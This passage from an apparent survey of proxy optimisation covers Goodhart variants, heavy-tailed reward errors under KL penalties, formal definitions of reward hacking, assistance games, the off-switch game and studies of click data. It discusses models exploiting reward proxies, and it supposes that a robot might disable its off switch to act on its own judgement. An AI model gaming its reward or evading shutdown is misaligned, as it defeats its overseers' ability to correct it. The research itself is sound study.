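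| λ | Share of answer C | Average reward | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Average reward keeps rising, but acceptance rises and then collapses. At first, training mostly moves the model from B to A, and the reward correctly ranks A above B. Once B is gone, the model can gain more reward only by moving to C, which scores 0.02 higher than A. C was too rare in the original data to lower the correlation much. Gans also proves that if the reward equals the probability that an answer is acceptable, training never lowers average acceptance, whatever the value of λ.

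### Four ways for the relationship to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four variants by what breaks the link between signal and target. A service that ranks videos by viewing time could suffer from all four.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Some viewing time comes from accidents, such as a viewer falling asleep, and these accidents will be overrepresented among the videos with the longest times. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is luck and discount it.

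*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Among people who watch for up to two hours an evening, those who watch longest may well enjoy it most. An agent that keeps someone watching for nine hours is relying on that pattern where nobody has checked it. The designers may have fitted a straight line to a curve, or people who watch for that long may do so for different reasons. Gans's answer C is an extremal case because the ordinary data hardly contained it.

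In *causal* Goodhart, the agent raises the signal in a way that doesn't affect the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model (a trained model that predicts human judgements and supplies the reward) may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and an assistant trained on it will write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a video service that starts the next video automatically adds viewing time without making any video more enjoyable.

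*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another person with their own goals, such as an uploader who writes misleading titles. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, people who already have such goals learn which metric the service uses. In the second, which they call the cobra effect, the service recruits people by paying for the metric. The name comes from a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a service pays uploaders for each minute watched, they will probably pad their videos.

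### When the error is only noise

The regressional case has an exact solution. The signal M is the sum of the user's utility U and noise E, so M = U + E. Suppose U and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent finds a video with a signal of 4.

The two components have the same distribution, so neither has a better claim than the other to have produced the high score. Their expected values must be equal and must add up to 4, which makes the expected utility 2. The densities agree. The probability of a utility u together with a noise of 4 − u is proportional to

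exp(−u²/2) × exp(−(4 − u)²/2) = exp(−4) × exp(−(u − 2)²)

and this has its peak at u = 2. Normal distributions make extreme values so rare that two moderately lucky draws are far more likely than one very lucky draw. For other variances,

expected utility = M × variance of U / (variance of U + variance of E)

The user gets half the utility that the signal indicates, but a higher signal still means more utility. In this model, optimising a noisy proxy is wasteful but never harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the result for normal errors as a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

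### Why the tails matter

The conclusion changes if large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a familiar example.

In this example, utility has the same distribution as before, but the noise exceeds x in size with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The table compares this noise, which has a variance of 3, with normal noise of the same variance. In both cases the signal's correlation with utility is 0.5.

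| Signal | Expected utility, normal noise | Expected utility, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

A designer who looked only at the correlation could not tell these proxies apart. At a signal of 4 the heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two, but at 20 it is nearly worthless. To score 20, a video needs either an extraordinary utility or one very large error. The chance that utility exceeds even 10 is less than one in 10²³, whereas an error above 20 occurs about once in 16,000 videos, so almost every video with that score has an ordinary utility. With normal noise, an agent would in practice never find a signal of 20, so an agent searching for extreme scores would find them only with the proxy that has the dangerous errors.

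*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. It assumes that utility and error are independent, that utility has a finite mean, and that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), with a sufficiently heavier tail than utility. Then, as an agent raises the minimum proxy score it accepts, the expected utility of the accepted items falls back to the average for all items. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit.

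"Catastrophic" here means no better than not optimising. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier account of the same work, objected that this outcome isn't very bad. The reply was that a company whose alignment training achieves nothing would still have a badly behaved model. Both points are fair. If the errors are independent, selection cannot make users worse off on average, so any explanation of real harm has to involve errors that depend on what is good for the user.

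### Penalties for straying from the start

Developers of language models try to limit such failures by keeping the trained model near its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. In Gans's example, λ is the weight on this penalty, and his multiplication rule is the exact solution.

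Whether the penalty protects anyone depends on the tails again. Consider a policy that copies the starting policy except on a fraction c/t of occasions, when it produces outputs with a reward above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and its KL is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / original chance of a reward above t)

Suppose that original chance is 1/(2t³), as with the heavy-tailed signal above, and that the gain c is 10. If t is 1,000, the model produces one freak output in 100, at a KL of about 0.16. If t is a million, it produces one in 100,000, at a KL of about 0.0003. As t grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same, and users notice no improvement because the policy has hardly changed. If the reward had the same variance but a normal distribution, a gain of 10 would require a KL of at least 12.5.

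Whether training would find such policies depends on how it proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it usually would. They think trouble is likely when developers hold KL to a fixed budget. A reward with an upper limit would prevent the problem, but it would also teach a stock-trading agent to ignore very large gains and losses. They prove, however, that when errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the KL penalty lets utility grow without limit.

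Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by another language model. A search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that producing one of them 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This suggests that the reward distribution has light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers have nevertheless measured overoptimisation in training experiments, where quality fell as the reward rose. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of utility.

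In Kwa and colleagues' example of error that depends on utility, utility is normal with variance 1. Items with a utility between −1 and 1 carry a normal error of variance 4, and all other items carry no error. The proxy looks good, since it is right on average at every level of utility and perfect for the best items. Yet a signal of 10 almost always comes from a middling item with an error of 9 or more, because a true utility of 10 is much rarer. As the signal rises, expected utility levels off at about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the algebra gives 1.) Making the proxy more accurate for the best items therefore makes the outcome of strong selection worse. If every item carried the larger error, expected utility would be a fifth of the signal and would keep rising.

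Where possible, Gans would train a model only to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that an answer is acceptable, and apply preferences afterwards by setting thresholds. He proves that this does at least as well for every later decision as building preferences into training, provided that building them in reduces the payoff from learning more and that the two resulting sets of predictions can be ranked by how informative they are. The approach can fail when people struggle to use probabilities, as happened when radiologists overrode well-calibrated AI assessments. It also does not correct a faulty score, so a developer who sampled hundreds of answers and kept the one with the highest reward would pick answer C too.

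### Leaving out something people value

Noise in a proxy is a milder error than an omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are hard to measure. The example below shows one possible course of events, with invented starting values.

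| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real because revenue and quality had been neglected in the feed. After the midpoint, each further increase in the proxy loses more value than it adds.

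Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something people value will eventually push utility below any given level. The conditions are that more of every attribute is better but uses up a limited resource, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad (which is typical when returns diminish), and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the theorem unsurprising because it assumes away improvements that help on several counts at once. A better search index, for instance, might raise revenue and quality without making anyone worse off. The objection bears on how soon the theorem applies, because an agent that keeps optimising will presumably use up such improvements first.

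One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the designers include the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource, let an agent that wastes no resources take a small step, and choose again. In the example, they would begin with revenue and quality and stop with each at 5. This provably increases utility, but the designers must notice when well-being, which they left out because they could not measure it, has fallen too far.

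*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the opposite mistake, in which a proxy rewards an intermediate step as well as the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward for being at the intermediate step, the agent can stay there and average M/20 indefinitely, which scores better under the proxy than reaching the goal. Similarly, a tutoring program that earned points for each exercise a student attempted might score higher by never letting her finish the course.

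Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies rule out such failures. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which has a higher true reward.

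Even the safe proxy is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can act at random, a 10 per cent chance of cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than the certainty of cleaning the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and two sums with really different weights will disagree about some pair of policies. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always some useful pair of proxy and true reward that is unhackable.

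If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

### A small sacrifice of engagement

An agent can also fail to serve users' preferences because its signal counts their choices without measuring how much each was worth. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows a user two items at each visit. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a small minority and −1 to everyone else, with an average value of zero. If one user in a hundred belongs to the minority, a niche item is worth 99 to her. Users pick whichever item they value more at that moment,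 or neither, and engagement is the number of visits on which they pick something.

When the minority of niche enthusiasts is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item. Users pick something on 84 per cent of visits when offered two popular items, but users outside the minority do so on only 76 per cent of visits when offered one popular item and one niche item. The platform can't find out who the enthusiasts are without accepting this loss.

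The alternative policy doesn't require the platform to measure utility. It begins with one item of each type and switches to two popular items once the user's choices make a niche taste less likely than it was at first. For most users, the switch comes after a single visit. A patient platform gives up much less engagement for the gain in utility. If the platform values the next visit at 99 per cent of the present one, engagement falls by 0.12 per cent and average utility rises by 53.4 per cent. If the platform values only the present visit, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and utility rises by 29.3 per cent.

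Nearly all of the 53 per cent gain goes to the minority. One user in a hundred gains about 99 per visit, which is about 1 when averaged over all users, compared with an average of 1.86 under the popular policy. The size of the result therefore depends on assuming that rarer tastes are worth more and on adding up utilities across people. In numerical tests with other distributions of taste and a platform that did not know the values in advance, Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern when few users liked niche items. These users always choose what they value most, so their loss does not come from impulsive choices like those in the two-system model.

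### When an imperfect proxy helps

An imperfect proxy can still help a model learn preferences from fewer expert examples. In medicine, law and education, developers often have a few judgements from experts and many from ordinary users. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for the ordinary users' judgements to reduce the number of expert examples needed, and describes how to adapt existing language models to achieve this reduction.

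As an invented example, suppose users' ratings sort 10,000 medical answers into five groups, and doctors would give every answer within a group the same mark. The users might rank the groups badly, perhaps preferring confident answers to correct ones. Doctors could then mark a few answers from each group and use those marks to correct the five group scores, instead of judging thousands of answers. The ratings would still be useful because they show which answers deserve the same mark. An agent that simply maximised the users' ratings would not get this benefit.

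In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues look for a guarantee that still holds when the proxy is optimised. They consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive, and they want a definition that excludes signals that were never related to the target. They say reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference. Gans's model meets this definition at a λ of 0.005 but not at 0.01.

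Their remedy replaces KL with another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence χ². For each output, divide the new probability by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the old policy's outputs. If r is the correlation under the old policy and must be positive, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the old policy. The proxy consists of a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². A new policy at distance χ² can shift the average of that remainder by at most the square root in the formula. Any larger gain in the proxy must reflect a real gain.

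In Gans's example, with r at 0.88 and λ at 0.035, χ² is 0.94. The formula guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 0.83, and the actual rate is 0.86. As λ approaches zero, χ² rises to 49 and the guarantee disappears, as it should, because acceptance has collapsed. Squaring the ratio also handles heavy tails, so the policy that gained 10 in reward with a KL of 0.16 has a χ² of about 200,000.

The drawback is that the new policy must not do anything much more often than the old one did. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* expects the method to help mainly where the starting model is already capable. It suits an assistant that can already write good answers and needs to write them more often, but it is of little use for discovering new behaviour.

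### Which assumptions a designer can check

The same proxy can help or harm depending on how far the agent moves from its starting policy, how the proxy's errors behave at high scores, and what the proxy omits. Developers can estimate how far the agent has moved because they have both policies. They can also sample the proxy's scores and look for heavy tails, although the absence of heavy tails is only indirect evidence about the proxy's errors.

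Estimating the correlation r requires measuring the target directly, for example through expert judgements or survey answers on a sample of ordinary outputs. That sample gives little evidence about independence, because the errors that matter occur in outputs the agent has not yet produced. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of smiling dummies. Designers can look for such failures only by measuring the target again on the optimised agent's outputs. Omitted values are even harder to find, since logs contain no data on a value that nobody thought to record.

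Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from people are perhaps best treated as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to maximise.

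## Theory: treating behaviour as evidence about preferences instead of as the goal

If a learned reward function is best treated as an aid, an agent needs a way to use people's behaviour without treating it as the goal to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't provide one, because it trains the policy against a single model of people's judgements. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that this can amplify the model's errors instead of averaging them out.

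The alternative is for the agent to keep a list of possible preferences, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(preference | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preference) × P(preference)

The agent then chooses the action that does best given all the probabilities. It uses clicks only as evidence and gets no reward for causing them. If someone clicks on a video with a misleading title, and the agent's model predicts that people click on such titles regardless of their preferences, the click barely changes the probabilities.

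In *What does an imperfect agent want?*, Armstrong argues that an agent has a direct reason to influence a person's answers to its questions if it defines her preferences as those answers. An agent that assumes her preferences already exist and tries to discover them has no such reason, at least initially. The drawback, he argues, is that people don't have access to a true reward function of their own, so the agent's conclusions depend on how it interprets their mistakes.

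### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this design into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

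Suppose a robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function from watching her drink coffee each morning. If it adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the game it tries to get coffee for her. The ordinary method also assumes that she acts as if no robot were there, but someone who knows a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it.

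Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples here, the robot will conclude that she prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

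They also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid of good and bad areas before the robot took over from a random starting point. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. In one reward-collecting demonstration, the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

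The same action can therefore mean different things depending on whether the user is trying to train the system. To train the system, Shirali's worker refuses songs she would have enjoyed. An agent that interpreted her refusals as dislike would underestimate how much she likes the singer.

### When asking beats acting

When a person can still correct an agent, the agent's uncertainty about preferences changes what it should do. But if the agent can learn nothing more and maximises expected reward, it should act on the average of the reward functions it thinks possible, just as it would if it were certain of that average.

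Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human stop it. The following version uses invented numbers and adds a small cost for interrupting. It is late, and a viewer has just finished an episode. The service can start the next one, stop, or ask her. Another episode is worth 10 to her if she really wants it and costs her 40 if she would rather sleep. A question costs her 1. If p is the service's probability that she wants another episode, then

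value of starting = 10p − 40(1 − p)

value of asking = 10p − 1

and stopping is worth 0.

| p | Start the episode | Ask, if she always answers correctly | Ask, if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −15 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 0.96 | 8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

If she always answers correctly, asking is better than starting when p is below 0.975. If one in ten of her answers is wrong, that threshold falls to about 0.946.

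The main theorem of the off-switch paper is that asking a person who never errs is at least as good as acting without asking, however confident the agent is, provided that asking carries no penalty. However, an agent that is certain of the person's preferences has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes we want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

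A confident agent stops asking, even when it is wrong. Suppose the service puts p at 0.99 on nights when the correct figure is 0.6. It starts the episode, and viewers lose 10 on average, whereas asking would have gained them 5. Making the service permanently unsure would not solve this, because it would then ask or stop when it should act. In the off-switch model, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The model also assumes that the human is the only source of information. A robot that could learn about her preferences from other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

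### Reading the designer's reward function as evidence

A reward function is also something a person produced, and an agent can treat it as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. It is reliable there, but it may be meaningless elsewhere. Their update rule is

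P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a candidate for the weights she meant. The term φ̃ is the average amount of each feature, such as grass or dirt, that the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the value of that behaviour if w is correct. The number β is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just by assigning a high value to all behaviour.

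In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt where possible and not over grass. She forgets about lava, and her training map contains none. Candidate reward functions that differ only in their weight on lava all predict the same behaviour on that map, so the update leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass but learns nothing about her preferences on lava, even if she gave it a weight of zero.

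This uncertainty would not help a robot that maximised expected reward. If it thought a square of lava was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the average would be 0 and it would drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample candidate weights from its distribution and plan for the worst of them. In simulations, it avoided lava far better than a robot that took Alice's weights literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

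A robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Their method assumes that the designer's errors are random, and it can't find a true reward function outside the set of candidates. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan extended it in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), where the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment and the robot combines them as independent evidence.

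A video service that used this method would guard against extremal Goodhart, because it would treat weights chosen for evenings with two hours of viewing as hardly any evidence about an evening with nine.

### Clicks, corrections and silence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one recipe for interpreting many kinds of behaviour. The agent has to know what options the person was choosing from, and what each option would mean for the agent's own conduct. It then applies the noisy-rational model:

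P(person chooses c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

where ψ(c) is the conduct that option c stands for, and r is its reward. In the table, the first four rows come from Jeon and colleagues and the last applies their recipe to a recommender.

| Behaviour | Options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two attempts | The two attempts | The attempts themselves |
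| Pushing a robot's arm aside | Every push the person could have made | The robot's path, bent to fit each push |
| Switching a robot off or leaving it alone | Off, or nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Rewarding or punishing | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Clicking on a recommendation | The items the person noticed, or none | Being shown each item |

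Silence counts as evidence because the person could have intervened. Suppose an assistant rewrites a paragraph in a formal style and the user leaves it alone. The assistant initially assigned a probability of 0.5 to her liking formal prose. Let β be 1, and let keeping the change be worth 2 more to her than undoing it if she likes formal prose, and 2 less if she doesn't. Her silence then raises the probability that she likes it to 0.88. If the effort of undoing the change makes that option worth 1.5 less to her, the probability rises only to 0.72. If she never read the paragraph, she made no choice and the probability should stay at 0.5.

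Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent can be wrong about which options a person chose from when nobody lists them. Boyan and colleagues met this problem with the LASER search engine, where users clicked near the top of any list, because a user who reads only the first three results has not rejected the twentieth.

To combine signals, the agent multiplies their probabilities, and it can give an unreliable signal such as a click a lower β. Researchers have since combined several signals to estimate what people value on Twitter. Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent once the agent knows the person's preferences. This is doubtful for engagement signals, because the impulse that makes someone click on a video may also keep her watching it, and the agent would then count that impulse twice.

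### Predicting behaviour and inferring mental states

The noisy-rational model treats every departure from rational choice as random. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms need a better account of how minds produce behaviour. They compare a designer to a submarine commander whose sonar records only how long echoes take to return. The commander can work backwards from those times to distances because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. They call working backwards from behaviour to a mental state an inversion problem, and they think most designers mistake it for a prediction problem.

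The same mistake occurs where temptation isn't involved. Developers often train software that reads X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, so it learns to predict what a radiologist would say. A hospital wants radiologists' considered judgement, but some research suggests that they may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such software that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

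One remedy they suggest is to compare signals that require different amounts of thought. If a type of post attracts many clicks but few people read it to the end or comment on it, the clicks probably reflect impulse. Another is to ask a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar people. A survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't.

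Even comments are partly impulsive, so comparing signals is not enough to estimate what a fully deliberate user would choose. The designer also has to extrapolate beyond the logged behaviour. Psychologists can usually say in which direction automatic behaviour errs, but rarely by how much. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mathematical models needed for this extrapolation do not exist, nor do techniques for building them into machine learning. The survey is more practical because it adds evidence from outside the behaviour, which the non-identifiability results show to be necessary. Using the survey, like using the two-system model, means treating people's reflective preferences as their real ones.

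### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods depend on P(behaviour | preference), a model of the person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. For any record of behaviour with continuous actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who differs from the agent's model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose preferences the agent infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

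This person is contrived, with a bias towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the record. Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between person and model

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, and c is larger when differences in preference show up more clearly in behaviour. The result requires behaviour to respond to preferences in a regular way. For instance, someone who already picks chocolate over vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to her. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires the divergence to fall by three quarters.

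Their experiments support the hopeful result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, its estimate of the pad's position improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate. But the unknown preference was a single number, and the theory assumes that the data can identify the right answer, which designers of a recommender can't rely on.

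Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that wrongly assuming people are noisily rational did far more damage to reward inference than the irrationality itself. One of their simulated people can see at most four steps ahead. She walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't seen a much better one further away, and a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two are nearly equal in value.

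A wrong model can also make an agent confident enough to stop asking. Suppose the late-night viewer always carries on watching and always regrets it. Under the service's model, she would carry on 73 per cent of the time if she wanted another episode and 27 per cent of the time if she would rather sleep. From even odds, four such evenings raise the service's probability that she wants another episode to 0.98. That is above the 0.975 threshold, so the service starts the next episode without asking.

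### From ten possible goals to language models

Keeping a distribution over preferences also takes a lot of computation. In the first exact method for the cooperative game, the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the calculation and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Even so, experiments before 2025 generally involved about ten possible goals or fewer.

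In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) raised the number of possible goals above 10⁴⁰⁰. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, where only the player can see the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the plan were mostly wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next action, then uses these predictions to search for good moves.

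With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero removed other misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two similar ones.

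The simulated player had to be designed as carefully as the assistant. Versions trained only to maximise reward finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Versions trained to imitate people from 18 recorded sessions predicted single actions well but built too slowly. A mixture of imitation and planning came closest to real players and seemed to produce the best assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues had an advantage most designers lack, because a computer could compare the house with the plan block by block during training.

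They only sketch how to train a language model in this way. Other researchers have focused on the narrower question of when an assistant should ask what the user means. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model to weigh asking against answering, using numerical costs given in the prompt.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the cooperative game without any training. In its system, REVOIR, a language model writes several hypotheses about the user's intent and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

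On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted first, as the theory recommends. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning did not by itself make them better at recognising when to ask.

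These users were language models, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that ran the test. REVOIR has no access to the true reward. A language model scores each candidate action against each hypothesis, and REVOIR picks the action with the highest weighted score. Regressional Goodhart still applies because REVOIR maximises an estimate of the reward, even though it no longer maximises anything the user does.

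## Laboratory studies: how well clicks, reading time and replies track what people value

Computer programs simulated the users in many of these experiments, so the researchers already knew what each user wanted. Researchers can't look up a real person's preferences, so they record a signal, such as a click, and ask someone for a considered judgement of the same item. The judgement is also a proxy, but when it disagrees with the signal, at least one of them must not match the person's preferences.

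### Where people look before they click

Boyan and colleagues could not tell from LASER's log whether users who clicked near the top of a list had ignored the lower results or had read them and trusted the engine's order. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, investigated this by tracking the eyes of 34 Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The eye recordings were usable for 29 of them. Five judges then ordered the results by how promising they looked, without knowing how Google had ranked them. When two judges each preferred one result in a pair, they agreed 89.5 per cent of the time, so clicks should not be expected to match a judge's opinion much more often than that.

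The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more, so position affected their choices even when they had seen both. In a second phase with 22 more students, a program secretly swapped the top two results for some of them and reversed the whole list for others. Students with reversed lists looked further down and clicked less, making 0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80. The average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had kept choosing the same pages from a list of ten, it would have moved to about 8.3, so the actual shift was roughly a quarter as large.

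Joachims and colleagues identify two biases in how people click on search results. Trust bias is the tendency to click on highly ranked results even when they have seen more relevant ones lower down. Quality bias means that clicks depend on the neighbouring results, so a mediocre page attracts clicks when the pages around it are worse. Because of these biases, the number of clicks a page receives is a poor measure of its relevance.

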